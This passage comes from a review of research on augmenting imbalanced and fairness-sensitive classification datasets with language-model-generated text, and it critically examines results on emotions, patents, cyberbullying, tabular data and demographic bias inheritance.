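Inoshita argues that texts of the wrong class do the most harm here, where the real signal is present but weak. To look for supporting evidence, he correlated macro F1 with properties of the added texts. Within a dataset, methods that added longer texts tended to score lower (average correlation −0.34). Methods that spread their texts more evenly over the classes also tended to score lower, but the correlation was weaker (−0.17). Methods that used a wider vocabulary tended to score higher (+0.51).

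Pooling all the datasets makes the first two correlations positive, at +0.35 for length and +0.72 for evenness. The pooled figures probably reflect how easy each dataset is, since the balanced ones happen to have high scores whatever the method. The within-dataset figures are more relevant, but a correlation of −0.17 across 11 methods is close to zero and gives no good reason to avoid balancing the classes. The figure for length is also hard to interpret, because the methods that change length most are the ones that use a language model, and their texts may have other faults.

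### Training steps and class budgets

All classifiers in the benchmark made three passes over their training data, whatever its size. With batches of 32 texts, this meant about 470 parameter updates for the unaugmented baseline and about 940 for the augmented classifiers. Some of the improvement over the baseline may therefore come from longer training.

AEDA's results make it likely that much of the gain comes from extra training on the same texts rather than from new content. AEDA only inserts punctuation, which adds no information about emotions such as grief or pride, yet it raised macro F1 on GoEmotions-28 from 0.182 to 0.284, 93% of EmbSMOTE's gain. Training for six passes over the original 5,000 texts, or simply duplicating texts, would settle the question, but the benchmark includes neither control.

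The gains from generated text also depend on the baseline. On GoEmotions-28, the six language-model methods scored 0.021 to 0.075 above a baseline that had half as many updates, but 0.027 to 0.081 below AEDA, which had as many updates as they did. On this evidence, adding Llama's texts was worse than showing the classifier the real texts again.

The methods also divided their 5,000 texts among the classes differently. CIEGAD and the method that generates from a label both aimed for more equal classes. Paraphrasing and editing start from existing texts, so they should roughly keep the original proportions. EmbSMOTE probably kept them too. On every dataset, between 58% and 61% of its added texts were distinct, close to the 63% that 5,000 random draws from 5,000 texts would give. Equalising the 28 emotions would have meant repeating texts from the rare ones so often that at most about 55% could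 have been distinct.

The method that Inoshita recommends for imbalanced data may not have reduced the imbalance. Its advantage over the label-based method could reflect the origin of the texts, their division among classes, or both. A cleaner test would give every method the same quota for each class.

Inoshita made 76 comparisons with EmbSMOTE and did not correct for their number. If there were no real differences, about four would still have passed the 5% threshold by chance. A correction would probably not change the main pattern, because the six language-model methods did worse than EmbSMOTE in all 18 comparisons on the three emotion datasets, with p-values of 0.009 or less. Under a strict correction, though, AugGPT and CIEGAD would no longer be significantly worse than EmbSMOTE on GoEmotions-28. The only two significant wins for language-model methods, by 0.007 and 0.002 on nearly balanced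 datasets, would also stop being significant.

### A claim to have mitigated three biases

Kumar and colleagues make the broader claim that generated data helped to address sampling, contextual and class-imbalance bias in a dataset of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. The original dataset has 133 dialogues, each labelled as high- or low-quality counselling, and low quality is the minority class. They set aside 36 dialogues for testing and had ChatGPT write a new version of each of the other 97. The classifiers then predicted whether each utterance came from a high- or low-quality dialogue.

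Balanced accuracy rose for all six transformers, by between 2 and 4 percentage points. DistilBERT improved most, from 0.55 to 0.59. The simpler models stayed near chance. Naive Bayes went from 0.49 to 0.50, a random forest went from 0.51 to 0.50, and an older type of neural network stayed at 0.50.

Even the best result, a balanced accuracy of 0.59, is weak. It means that the recalls for the two classes add up to 1.18. If DistilBERT recognised 98% of the utterances from high-quality dialogues, it would have found only 20% of those from low-quality ones, up from 12% before augmentation. Its overall accuracy was 89% before and after augmentation.

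The improvement probably didn't come from better class balance. Kumar and colleagues state that their method did not target the minority class and that they did not expect it to contribute much to performance. Each real dialogue led to one generated dialogue, so the training set doubled in size while the class proportions should have stayed about the same. The study has no control with repeated real dialogues.

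The small test set also makes the result less certain. Utterances from the same dialogue share a therapist, a client and a topic, so the test set is closer to 36 independent cases than to thousands. Only some of the 36 dialogues are low quality, so one or two unusual ones could shift the minority recall by several points. The results table has no error bars. All six transformers improved, but they shared the same generated dialogues and test set, so their results aren't six independent confirmations.

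The experiment didn't measure the other two biases. Showing that sampling bias had fallen would require comparing the data with the population of counselling sessions, for instance by topic. Showing that contextual bias had fallen would require testing whether the classifiers relied less on something irrelevant, such as a topic that is common in low-quality sessions. Kumar and colleagues treat the rise in balanced accuracy as a sign that inherent bias had decreased, but a classifier can become slightly more accurate on a rare class without any change in sampling or contextual bias.

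An expert also rated the generated dialogues. The average was 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as empathy and competence, and 96% of the dialogues kept the original context. Those averages combine high- and low-quality counselling, so they don't show whether ChatGPT wrote convincing examples of low-quality counselling, the class the dataset lacks.

### Copies of real examples as a control

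*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) includes the copying control that the two previous studies lack. The task was to assign one or more of 64 labels to patents for assistive technology, such as hearing aids and wheelchairs. The smallest setting had 165 real patents, and 58 of the labels had only two or three examples each. Six open models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, each wrote 22,000 to 28,000 texts for requested combinations of labels.

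The main measure was micro F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing one F1 score, so common labels count for more than in macro F1. The table shows results with 165 real patents for two classifiers, BERT-for-Patents (a version of BERT adapted to patents) and ModernBERT (a newer general-purpose model). Focal loss is a form of reweighting that reduces the influence of examples the classifier already gets right.

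| Training data | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| The same, with focal loss | 0.483 | 0.074 |
| Real patents + random word edits (EDA) | 0.354 | 0.392 |
| Real patents + AugGPT rephrasings | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Copies of the real patents | 0.678 | 0.354 |
| Real patents + best generated texts | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Generated texts raised the micro F1 of BERT-for-Patents from 0.120 to 0.702, but copying the 165 patents until the training set was just as large raised it almost as much, to 0.678. The original classifier had hardly been trained. In batches of 16, ten passes over 165 patents give at most 110 updates, while a single pass over 25,000 texts gives more than 1,500.

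The remaining 0.024 may come from the content of the generated texts, but this is uncertain because the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.017 and 0.018. The score of 0.702 is also from the best generator, while full generation averaged 0.663, slightly less than copying. On macro F1, which matters more for rare labels, the best generated data reached 0.475 and copying reached 0.423.

Some of the benefit also depended on naming the labels in the instructions. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed the names, one generator's score fell from 0.693 to 0.593, below the score from copying. Masking the names in both training and test texts reduced the best score only from 0.702 to 0.654, which shows that the classifier wasn't simply matching label names.

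The ModernBERT results are more favourable to generated text. Copying barely helped the model, while generated texts raised its score to 0.622, which is 0.268 higher than with copying. This would be the best evidence in the study that generated text adds something copies can't, but the ModernBERT scores are sensitive to numerical precision. In a rerun at higher precision, the focal-loss score rose from 0.074 to 0.199, and the score after training on generated texts alone rose from 0.183 to 0.274. The size of the advantage over copying therefore needs to be confirmed.

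The researchers also fixed the total number of training examples and varied the share that was generated. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.678 with only copies of real texts and 0.290 with only generated texts. Its best score, 0.704, came when 70–80% of the examples were generated and the rest were copies. Replacing the real texts entirely was therefore far worse than adding generated texts to them, even though there were only 165 different real texts.

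*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same for cyberbullying, with a milder imbalance. The study used 2,192 WhatsApp messages, 30% of them harmful, from school pupils who had acted out bullying situations. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Grok-2 each wrote new conversations about the same situations and then labelled the messages. The table gives results on 439 real test messages, averaged over ten runs of a BERT classifier.

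| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| Real messages, repeated twice | 81.6 | 77.6 |
| Real messages, minority class upsampled | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Real + 40% as many GPT-4 messages | 82.2 | 78.1 |
| Real + 200% as many GPT-4 messages | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4 messages only (200%) | 69.8 | 42.1 |

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that generated data from all three generators improved on the real data. The best of 15 mixtures (three generators, each with five amounts of generated data up to 100%) raised accuracy by 1.3 points, or about six of the 439 test messages. The 15 mixtures averaged 81.5% accuracy, almost exactly what the classifier reached when trained on the real messages twice. On macro F1, the best mixture beat ordinary upsampling by 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

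The 69.8% accuracy in the last row means that the classifier had learned to call almost everything harmless, since 69.7% of the test messages were.

When given the annotation guidelines in its prompt, GPT-4 classified 83.1% of the test messages correctly, more than any classifier trained on its data. A team that can afford to run GPT-4 on every message may not need a smaller classifier.

### Tables

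For tabular data, the most favourable result comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose method varies its prompts to make the generated rows more diverse. They took ten datasets, removed 80% of the minority rows from each training set, and used several methods to restore the balance. The downstream classifier was XGBoost, and they repeated each experiment three times. These are the average F1 scores:

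| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All original minority rows | 0.824 |
| Diversity-focused language model | 0.800 |
| CTGAN (another kind of neural generator) | 0.772 |
| SMOTE-NC | 0.758 |
| Pred-LLM | 0.735 |
| No oversampling | 0.724 |
| TapTap | 0.718 |
| GReaT | 0.683 |
| SMOTE | 0.451 |

On average, the diversity-focused method recovered about three quarters of the performance the classifier had lost because of the missing rows. The three earlier language-model methods in the table, Pred-LLM, TapTap and GReaT, did no better than SMOTE-NC, a version of SMOTE for tables with categorical columns, and two of them did worse than no oversampling.

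Plain SMOTE's score of 0.451 looks like the result of a faulty set-up. On a credit-card dataset its F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.97 for no oversampling. On census incomes it averaged 0.399 with no variation between runs. A classifier that labelled everyone a high earner would score about the same if a quarter of people were high earners. SMOTE-NC is the fairer comparison, and the language model beat it by an average of 0.043.

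About nine tenths of that advantage comes from three of the ten datasets: census incomes, German credit records and a bank's marketing data. On the other seven, the two methods differ by less than 0.02. Without oversampling, XGBoost also did worst on those three datasets, with F1 scores from 0.11 to 0.47.

Those scores may be low simply because the classifier rarely predicted the minority class. Lowering its decision threshold would correct that without any new rows. On the German credit records, the apparently broken SMOTE scored 0.460, higher than the diversity-focused method's 0.442. The comparison includes no class weights or tuned threshold, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the content of the generated rows.

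The average F1 may not measure performance on the minority class for every dataset either. On the credit-card data, the method had an F1 of 0.976 but an AUC of only 0.898. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. A classifier with an F1 of 0.976 on a rare class would have a higher AUC, so this F1 probably measures performance on the common class.

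### Conditions under which gains appear

Gains over training on real data alone are largest when real data is scarce. In the patent study, these gains shrink as the amount of real data grows. Each cell gives micro F1, then macro F1, for BERT-for-Patents.

| Real patents | Real data only | Best augmented |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 / 0.021 | 0.702 / 0.475 |
| 781 | 0.239 / 0.028 | 0.763 / 0.548 |
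| 1,409 | 0.637 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.597 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 / 0.646 | 0.883 / 0.702 |

The gains in the first two rows are largely due to how poorly the classifier trained on so few patents. With 781 patents and no augmentation, its micro F1 ranged from 0.000 to 0.532 across five runs. Random word edits raised micro F1 to 0.750, almost as much as generated texts did.

The last row is more relevant to rare classes. With all 9,566 patents, micro F1 hardly changed, but macro F1 rose by 0.056, and rarer labels tended to gain more. Eight of the 64 labels, all common, got slightly worse. This is the pattern a team would hope for, and undertraining is a less likely explanation because the baseline had thousands of updates. However, the result came from the best of many settings again, this time using paraphrases of real patents, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran the copying control only with 165 patents.

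On scientific abstracts with 336 labels, they also found a smaller gain when there was more real data. Generated texts raised micro F1 from 0.309 to 0.496 with 652 real abstracts, and from 0.473 to 0.514 with 1,630. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the advantage over no oversampling fell from 0.087 when they kept 10% of the minority rows to 0.034 when they kept half.

Generated text also seems to do better against cheaper methods when real examples are scarce, though the evidence for this is thinner. Inoshita reports that Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky compared language models with established augmentation methods on six datasets and three classifiers in 2025, and found that language models had an advantage only with very few seed examples. Inoshita's own test on GoEmotions-13 is consistent with this. CIEGAD scored higher than EmbSMOTE with 500 real texts (0.079 against 0.074) and with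 1,000 (0.200 against 0.184), but lower with 2,000 (0.380 against 0.394) and 5,000 (0.521 against 0.597).

However, CIEGAD's two leads are smaller than the variation between runs. These classifiers were also barely trained, since three passes over 500 real and 500 added texts give about 95 updates. A macro F1 below 0.08 is useless in practice.

Differences in the amount of data may also explain why published gains fail to carry over. The LLM2LLM paper reported improvements of up to 52.6% on TREC and 39.8% on a film review dataset with very little data. In Inoshita's benchmark, with 5,000 real texts, the same method raised macro F1 on TREC from 0.903 to 0.935 but lowered it on the film reviews from 0.874 to 0.868.

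The amount of real data also affects which kind of generated text works best. Yousefiramandi and Cooney estimated the distribution gap for each set of generated patents by measuring its distance from real patents. With 165 real patents, sets further from the real ones tended to give larger gains (the correlation between distance and gain was +0.95), because paraphrasing produced only about 400 realistic texts, too few to train the classifier, while full generation produced about 25,000 less realistic ones. With 1,409 real patents, both methods produced enough text, and the more realistic sets tended to give larger gains (a correlation of −0.73). A small distribution gap therefore matters most once the classifier has enough examples to learn from.

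Generating extra examples also helps only if the model can and does write text that belongs to the rare class. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie, now a very old model, on the toxic and non-toxic parts of six datasets. They discarded any generated text to which a classifier trained on the real data did not confidently assign the intended label. For one hate speech dataset, only 1,521 of the 42,540 texts generated as toxic were kept. Adding the generated data did not improve hate speech detection, but it modestly improved the detection of patronising language. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that the model's safety filter restricted hateful text more than subtle condescension.

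Later models also differ in this respect. The models in the cyberbullying study all received the same prompt, which explicitly asked for profanity and strong language. The share of harmful messages was 6.6% for GPT-4, 17.2% for Llama 3 and 65.3% for Grok-2. Adding as many GPT-4 messages as there were real ones would have cut the harmful share from 30% to about 18%, raising the ratio of harmless to harmful messages from 2.3 to about 4.5.

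A better generator can help. When Inoshita replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a newer model of the same size, CIEGAD's macro F1 on GoEmotions-28, the most imbalanced dataset, rose from 0.229 to 0.281. This removed more than 80% of the gap with EmbSMOTE, which scored 0.292, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. On GoEmotions-13, the same change removed only about a third of the gap. Inoshita argues that the real obstacle is the method of generation rather than the quality of the generator, but the GoEmotions-28 result suggests that the generator matters too.

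None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model as the generator. The text benchmark and the patent study used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues used a reduced version of GPT-2. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would write examples of a rare class. Size alone also doesn't predict the outcome among small models. In the patent study with 165 real examples, the best texts for BERT-for-Patents came from a 4-billion-parameter model and the worst from an 8-billion-parameter one.

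## Does adding generated data narrow or widen gaps between demographic groups?

Generated data has narrowed gaps between demographic groups in some experiments and widened them in others. The effect depends largely on which model generates the data and whether the new examples cover combinations of group and label that the real data lacks. Improving recall on a rare class does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

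Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, propose a measure that separates the effect of the generated data from any gap that existed before. Let *u_k(D)* be the performance of a classifier trained on dataset *D* when it is tested on real members of group *k*. Switching from the real data *D* to the generated data *D̃* then changes the gap between groups *k* and *s* by

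$$\left[u_k(\tilde{D}) - u_k(D)\right] - \left[u_s(\tilde{D}) - u_s(D)\right]$$

The comparison works equally well if *D̃* mixes real and generated data. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82% for men and falls from 80% to 76% for women, the gap has grown by 6 percentage points.

A generator may also imitate some groups less well than others. Andrey and colleagues expect this for groups with few real examples, groups whose members vary a lot, and groups whose attributes are related in ways too complicated for the generator to represent. They studied statistical graph models, but a language model learning about a group from a handful of records has the same difficulty.

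### Bias inheritance in a profession classifier

The most detailed evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who call the transfer of a generator's biases "bias inheritance". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to name a person's profession from a short biography. The real biographies came from the web and covered 300 men and 300 women in each of six professions: architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer. Llama also wrote the generated biographies, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training data. The test set had 150 men and 150 women per profession.

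Li and colleagues deliberately built bias into most of the generated data. In three "contextual" prompt types, they described one person by a single attribute such as gender, by several attributes, or only by a name. In three "contrastive" types, they described two colleagues in the same ways and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". In a seventh, neutral type, they asked for a 100-word biography of someone such as a nurse without specifying the person's gender, which was left to Llama.

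Accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's for every type of prompt and every share of generated data. Contrastive prompts lowered accuracy on women's biographies more than contextual prompts did. The two most harmful kinds were contrastive prompts that stated the attributes and contextual prompts that only gave a name. The p-value for the difference between men and women is about 10⁻¹⁴, but it was calculated from results that are not independent, because they share one set of 1,800 test biographies.

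The study's design makes the cause hard to identify. Llama both generated the data and was trained on it, so a separate classifier such as BERT might give different results. The published description also doesn't specify whether 3,600 is the number of real biographies or the size of the whole training set. If it is the whole set, a 50% share of generated data means the model trained on half as many real biographies, which may explain part of the drop on women.

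Another problem with the contextual prompt that gives only a name is that its published form doesn't mention a profession. If Li and colleagues used the resulting biographies in questions whose answer was "architect", many of the biographies would have had the wrong label. Such label errors are separate from gender bias, but they would not explain why accuracy on men went up.

### What the neutral prompt did

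The results from the neutral prompt matter most because that prompt is much closer to ordinary practice. A team that wants to fill gaps in its data would not ask for a biography of the more outstanding of two colleagues.

A generator can widen a gap between demographic groups even when its prompt doesn't tell it to treat them differently. In a hiring task, a neutral prompt led to larger disparities than any of six biased prompts. When Li and colleagues tried to restore accuracy on women's biographies, they included the neutral prompt among the cases that needed a remedy.

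Llama's neutral biographies were more often about women in every profession except architect, including professor and software engineer, so a shortage of women in the generated data can't explain the lower accuracy on women. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama's original training data contained more text about men, and that biased examples then made the model rely more on traits associated with men.

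Another possible explanation is that generated text makes up a larger share of the examples for one group than for the other. If a team added 3,600 neutral biographies to the 3,600 real ones, and 70% of the new ones (an invented figure) were about women, generated text would make up 58% of the women's biographies but only 38% of the men's. Li and colleagues found that in most cases the generated texts differed clearly from the real ones in the model's internal representations. The model would therefore learn from less realistic examples for women than for men. Nobody has tested this, but a team could add equal numbers of generated biographies of men and women and check whether the gap shrinks.

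### Pay, hiring and other models

Li and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models to recommend a salary for each person in 60 real biographies per profession, half of them women's. For the hiring task, they asked each model to choose among eight candidates described as having similar qualifications, with one man's and one woman's name from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). Each model did this 60 times per profession. The models had been fine-tuned to name professions, so any change in their salary recommendations or hiring choices was a side effect.

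After Llama trained on its own biographies, the salaries it recommended rose for both genders, but more for men, with every biased prompt type except the contrastive one that used names. In hiring, Spanish candidates did better, especially men, and Arabic candidates did worse in almost every setting. It is uncertain how the effect depends on the amount of generated data. Li and colleagues report in the final paper that the extra gain for Spanish men was clearest at 5% and 10% generated data, but in the first version they reported it at 20% and 50%.

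Other models did not all move in the same direction:

| Model that wrote and learned from the data | Recommended pay | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rose more for men | Spanish men gained most, Arabic candidates lost |
| Qwen3, four sizes from 0.6B to 8B | Rose more for men | Women's share fell |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Rose more for women | Women's share rose |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fell for men, rose for women | Women's share rose |

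The GPT-4o-mini experiment was much larger. It started with 89,600 real biographies from seven professions and replaced half of them with generated ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the later stages of GPT-4o-mini's training, which aim at values such as fairness, made it favour women, and that its own biased data then strengthened this tendency. The larger dataset or the replacement of real data could also have contributed. But the DeepSeek model, which is built on a Qwen model and had the same set-up as the Qwen models, also moved in women's favour. This makes it more likely that a model's later training can reverse the direction of the shift.

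Larger models were not safer. Within the Qwen family, the pay gap generally widened with size, though more slowly among the larger models.

A shift towards women narrows a gap only if women were already behind. When the candidates are equally qualified, the fair share is one half, so a model that already chose women 60% of the time would become less fair if that rose to 70%. Pay is harder to judge because the men and women in the real biographies have different careers, so the change in the pay gap after training is more informative than the gap itself.

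### Culture and offensive language

In the experiments on culture, the real training data consisted of 2,833 questions from international opinion surveys. For the contextual prompts, Llama answered the same questions as, for example, a person influenced by Spanish culture. For the contrastive prompts, it judged which of two people would agree more with a statement. Li and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on 16 datasets for detecting spam, vulgarity, hate speech, insults or prejudice.

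They considered nine of these datasets, such as those for spam and hate speech detection, only indirectly related to bias. On these, macro F1 generally improved when 10% or 20% of the training data was generated. They considered the other seven, such as those for misogyny and insult detection, directly related to bias. On these, macro F1 fell even with small amounts of generated data and kept falling as the share grew.

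The division is debatable, though. One of the "indirect" datasets covers hate speech against immigrants and women, which is about as closely related to bias as the general insults in the "direct" group. Regrouping some datasets might weaken the contrast.

These results also provide little evidence about fairness in toxicity detection. Toxicity classifiers commonly flag harmless posts more often when the posts mention a particular group, and a study has to compare false alarms between groups to detect this. Li and colleagues report macro F1 for each culture. Each culture has its own datasets and tasks, so score differences between cultures partly reflect how hard those datasets are.

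In a story-writing task, the share of negative adjectives fell for characters with Spanish names, but at 20% and 50% generated data it rose for characters with Arabic names. This may be because Llama produces worse training data about cultures it represents less accurately. Its answers to the survey questions were further from real people's answers for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish culture.

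### Repeated rounds and three remedies

Li and colleagues also repeated the gender experiment over several rounds, each time mixing 3,600 real biographies with an equal number of neutral generated ones. Accuracy fell for both men and women, which looks more like a general loss of quality than a bias in men's favour. Recommended pay rose for men and fell for women. In hiring, Arabic candidates fell further behind and Spanish candidates did better, though the improvement for Spanish candidates narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

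They tested three remedies on the cases with the worst effects. One puts a sentence in front of each generated text to warn that it may contain bias. Another hides names and cultural labels and replaces words such as "he" and "she" with "they". The last adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{align} = \left(E_{real}[\phi(x,y)] - E_{gen}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

Here φ is the model's internal representation of a question and its answer, and *E* is the average over the real or the generated examples. The penalty pushes the model to represent real and generated examples similarly.

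All three remedies reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies, the warning most of all. The penalty worked best for pay and hiring, and masking was weaker on all these tasks. With a 50% share of generated data, the penalty still left some pay results slightly worse than without generated data. None of the remedies helped much with the cultural classification tasks when the prompt had stated a single culture. With GPT-4o-mini, where results for men had worsened, masking raised men's pay and their share of hires, but a gap remained.

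The evidence for these remedies is thin. The p-values are 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the penalty. A strict correction for testing three remedies would lower the threshold to 0.017, and none of them would pass. The penalty also compares only overall averages. If the generated women were too junior and the generated men too senior by the same amount, the errors could cancel out, making the penalty zero.

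### Balancing the number of men and women

Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, tested whether adding generated data can reduce unfairness. They used two datasets with fewer women than men, one on German credit applicants and one on graduate admissions at Berkeley, and added generated records of women until the numbers were equal. They compared GReaT, a small version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tabular data, with CTGAN and SMOTE.

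The table gives results for a random forest on 20% of the real German data. The error gap is the average of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and true negative rate.

| Training data | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, men reduced to the number of women | 0.730 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| Real + CTGAN women | 0.760 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
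| Real + GReaT women | 0.760 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Real + SMOTE women | 0.775 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| GReaT rows only, both sexes | 0.695 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

GReaT nearly halved the error gap compared with the first row, but the difference in how often men and women got a favourable prediction grew from 0.013 to 0.072. Whether GReaT made the classifier fairer depends on the measure. SMOTE did better than GReaT on all three measures with far less computation. The classifier trained only on generated rows had the smallest error gap but was also the least accurate.

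All these differences are small for a test set of 200 people. GReaT's accuracy advantage over the first row amounts to six applicants. Ronval and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 random splits, in which the test data also came from the balanced datasets. GReaT's error gap was 0.074 (standard deviation 0.039), compared with 0.095 (standard deviation 0.057) for real data alone. They found that most differences were not statistically significant.

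On the Berkeley data, GReaT left the statistical parity difference unchanged at 0.177 and the error gap unchanged at 0.179. SMOTE had the highest AUC of the methods, at 0.670, but its statistical parity difference was 0.398, more than twice that of any other method.

The baseline is also weak. It discards real examples of men until the sexes are equally represented, which leaves it less data to learn from than the other methods. The study doesn't compare these methods with a classifier trained on the full, unbalanced data, which is what most teams start with, so it can't show that adding generated examples of women is better than leaving the data alone.

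### Filling the rare combinations of group and label

Adding generated data to equalize the numbers of men and women may not narrow the gap between them if the generated examples of women have the wrong mix of labels. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, explain why by dividing the data into four cells, one for each combination of two groups and two labels. They study classifiers that apply the same rule to everyone and don't use group membership as an input, which can still have an equal opportunity gap.

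One is that the positive label may be rarer in one group. Suppose that 20% of younger patients' messages are urgent but only 10% of older patients', and that a team adds urgent messages from older patients until their rate is also 20%. For a message with content *x*, this multiplies the odds that the ideal classifier gives to "urgent" by

$$1 + (OR - 1)\,\omega_B(x)$$

*OR* is the odds of an urgent message among younger patients divided by the odds among older ones, here 0.25/0.111 = 2.25. *ω_B(x)* is the share of older patients among the senders of urgent messages like *x*. If older patients send 80% of the urgent messages about falls at home, the odds that such a message is urgent double. A
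 probability of 35% rises to 52%, so the classifier flags the message. A message about a sports injury keeps its old probability if no older patient sends urgent messages like it. The added examples therefore raise recall mainly for the group that lacked them.

The other reason is group size. Dizziness may be a warning sign in an 80-year-old and usually harmless in a 25-year-old. If nearly all the training messages come from younger patients, the classifier learns that dizziness is harmless, even if both groups have the same rate of emergencies. Adding examples from older patients corrects this.

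Filling all four cells to the size of the largest removes both causes. Under certain conditions, this narrows the equal opportunity gap by at least a fixed amount minus a term proportional to the square root of the generator's error. The error has the largest effect in the cells that need the most generated examples. One condition is that the disadvantaged group is overrepresented among the positive cases that the classifier only just misses.

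The clinic's 1,000 messages include 846 non-urgent messages from younger patients but only six urgent ones from older patients. Bringing every combination of age group and urgency up to 846 messages would take 2,384 generated messages. Of the 846 urgent messages from older patients, 840 would be generated, so the classifier would learn what these messages look like almost entirely from the generator's output.

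Ma, Zhang and Zhang tested the theory in simulations with SMOTE, a similar method, ADASYN, and reweighting. Full balancing gave much smaller gaps over most of the range, and SMOTE and ADASYN usually did better than reweighting. The results became unstable when the disadvantaged group had almost no examples left, which is when extra data is most needed. A language model could add outside knowledge in that case, but the simulations did not include one.

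A gap between groups can also remain when every combination of group and label has the same number of examples. If older patients describe their strokes more vaguely than younger patients do, their emergencies are harder to recognise however many examples the classifier is trained on.

*Bridge the Gap* (2026) provides some support for using a language model to add examples of a specific combination of group and label, such as the clinic's older patients with emergencies. The paper is about automated scoring of answers from the California Science Test, where the scoring model was biased against high-scoring students who were still learning English. Augmentation with a language model reduced this bias and maintained overall scoring performance. It improved fairness about as much as adding real answers did, which is a demanding baseline that few other studies use.

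Balanced generation has also worked for medical images, with an image generator in place of a language model. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Adding 40,000 generated image slices, balanced by age and sex, to 40,000 real ones raised the lowest score among ten age and sex groups from 0.17 to 0.31 and the average across the groups from 0.78 to 0.85.

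With only 500 real slices, adding the same 40,000 generated ones did harm. Generated slices made up 99% of the data, compared with 50% in the successful case. In the patent study, by contrast, gains were largest when real data was scarcest.

### Why overall accuracy and group gaps can move in opposite directions

The earlier one-feature example, in which the classifier flags messages that score below a cutoff, can show how this happens. Suppose older patients describe their symptoms less typically, so their urgent messages score −0.5 on average instead of −1. Ten per cent of incoming messages are urgent, and older patients send 15% of both the urgent and the non-urgent messages.

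| Cutoff | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (extreme imbalance in training) | 7% | 2% | 4 points | 91% |
| −1.1 (training on the real 9 to 1 ratio) | 46% | 27% | 19 points | 93% |
| 0 (training on balanced classes) | 84% | 69% | 15 points | 84% |

With balanced classes, the classifier finds far more emergencies in both groups and the gap narrows, but accuracy falls by 9 points because non-urgent messages are so common that the added false alarms outnumber the extra emergencies found. Ma, Zhang and Zhang make the same point more generally: full balancing is nearly ideal for a population in which all four combinations of group and class are the same size, but a classifier trained on the original data may still be more accurate on the real population.

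The first row has the smallest gap because the classifier finds almost no emergencies in either group. In the simulations, too, the gap first grew and then shrank as positive cases in one group became rarer, because true positive rates collapsed in both groups. A team therefore needs to look at each group's recall as well as the gap.

Overall accuracy can also rise while a gap widens. If generated data raises accuracy by 2 points for the younger patients, who send 85% of the messages, and lowers it by 8 points for the older ones, overall accuracy rises by half a point and the gap widens by 10 points.

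Biased test labels can also produce a conflict. Subah (2024), in *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness*, used GPT-4o to generate versions of the Compas data on reoffending. Subah used one general prompt with no mention of fairness and six that each included a fairness criterion, such as equal rates of favourable outcomes, equal true positive rates or "fairness" in general. Subah then evaluated the data with several kinds of classifier, including decision trees and random forests.

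The fairness prompts often reduced bias but also lowered accuracy. Subah attributes this partly to bias in the real data used as the benchmark. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a classifier that predicts equal risk for equal conduct will disagree with the recorded outcomes more often, and each disagreement will count as an error. Lower accuracy may therefore reflect less bias, but it may also mean that the generated data is worse. In experiments by Recasens and colleagues, the instruction to balance the labels also lowered accuracy for Qwen-70B.

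Subah also found that balanced samples of records reduced bias, and that prompts with only 20 to 40 real records gave the best combination of realism and fairness. The second result fits Recasens and colleagues' finding that longer prompts make a generator copy skew more closely.

### Clinical notes and the missing error rates

Doctors rarely record social problems such as unstable housing, and these problems affect disadvantaged patients most, so they are a natural subject for generated training text. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to find six topics in the medical notes of cancer patients in Boston: employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support. Only 3% of the 29,869 training sentences mentioned any of these topics, and 20 mentioned housing problems. The researchers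 used GPT-3.5 to generate about 1,800 more sentences on the topics, without including real notes in the prompts.

The table gives macro F1 on real notes without and with the generated sentences. An adverse mention is one that may call for support, such as unemployment.

| Classifier | Any mention | Adverse mentions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| Flan-T5 base | 0.36 → 0.49 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
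| Flan-T5 large | 0.42 → 0.60 | 0.27 → 0.49 |
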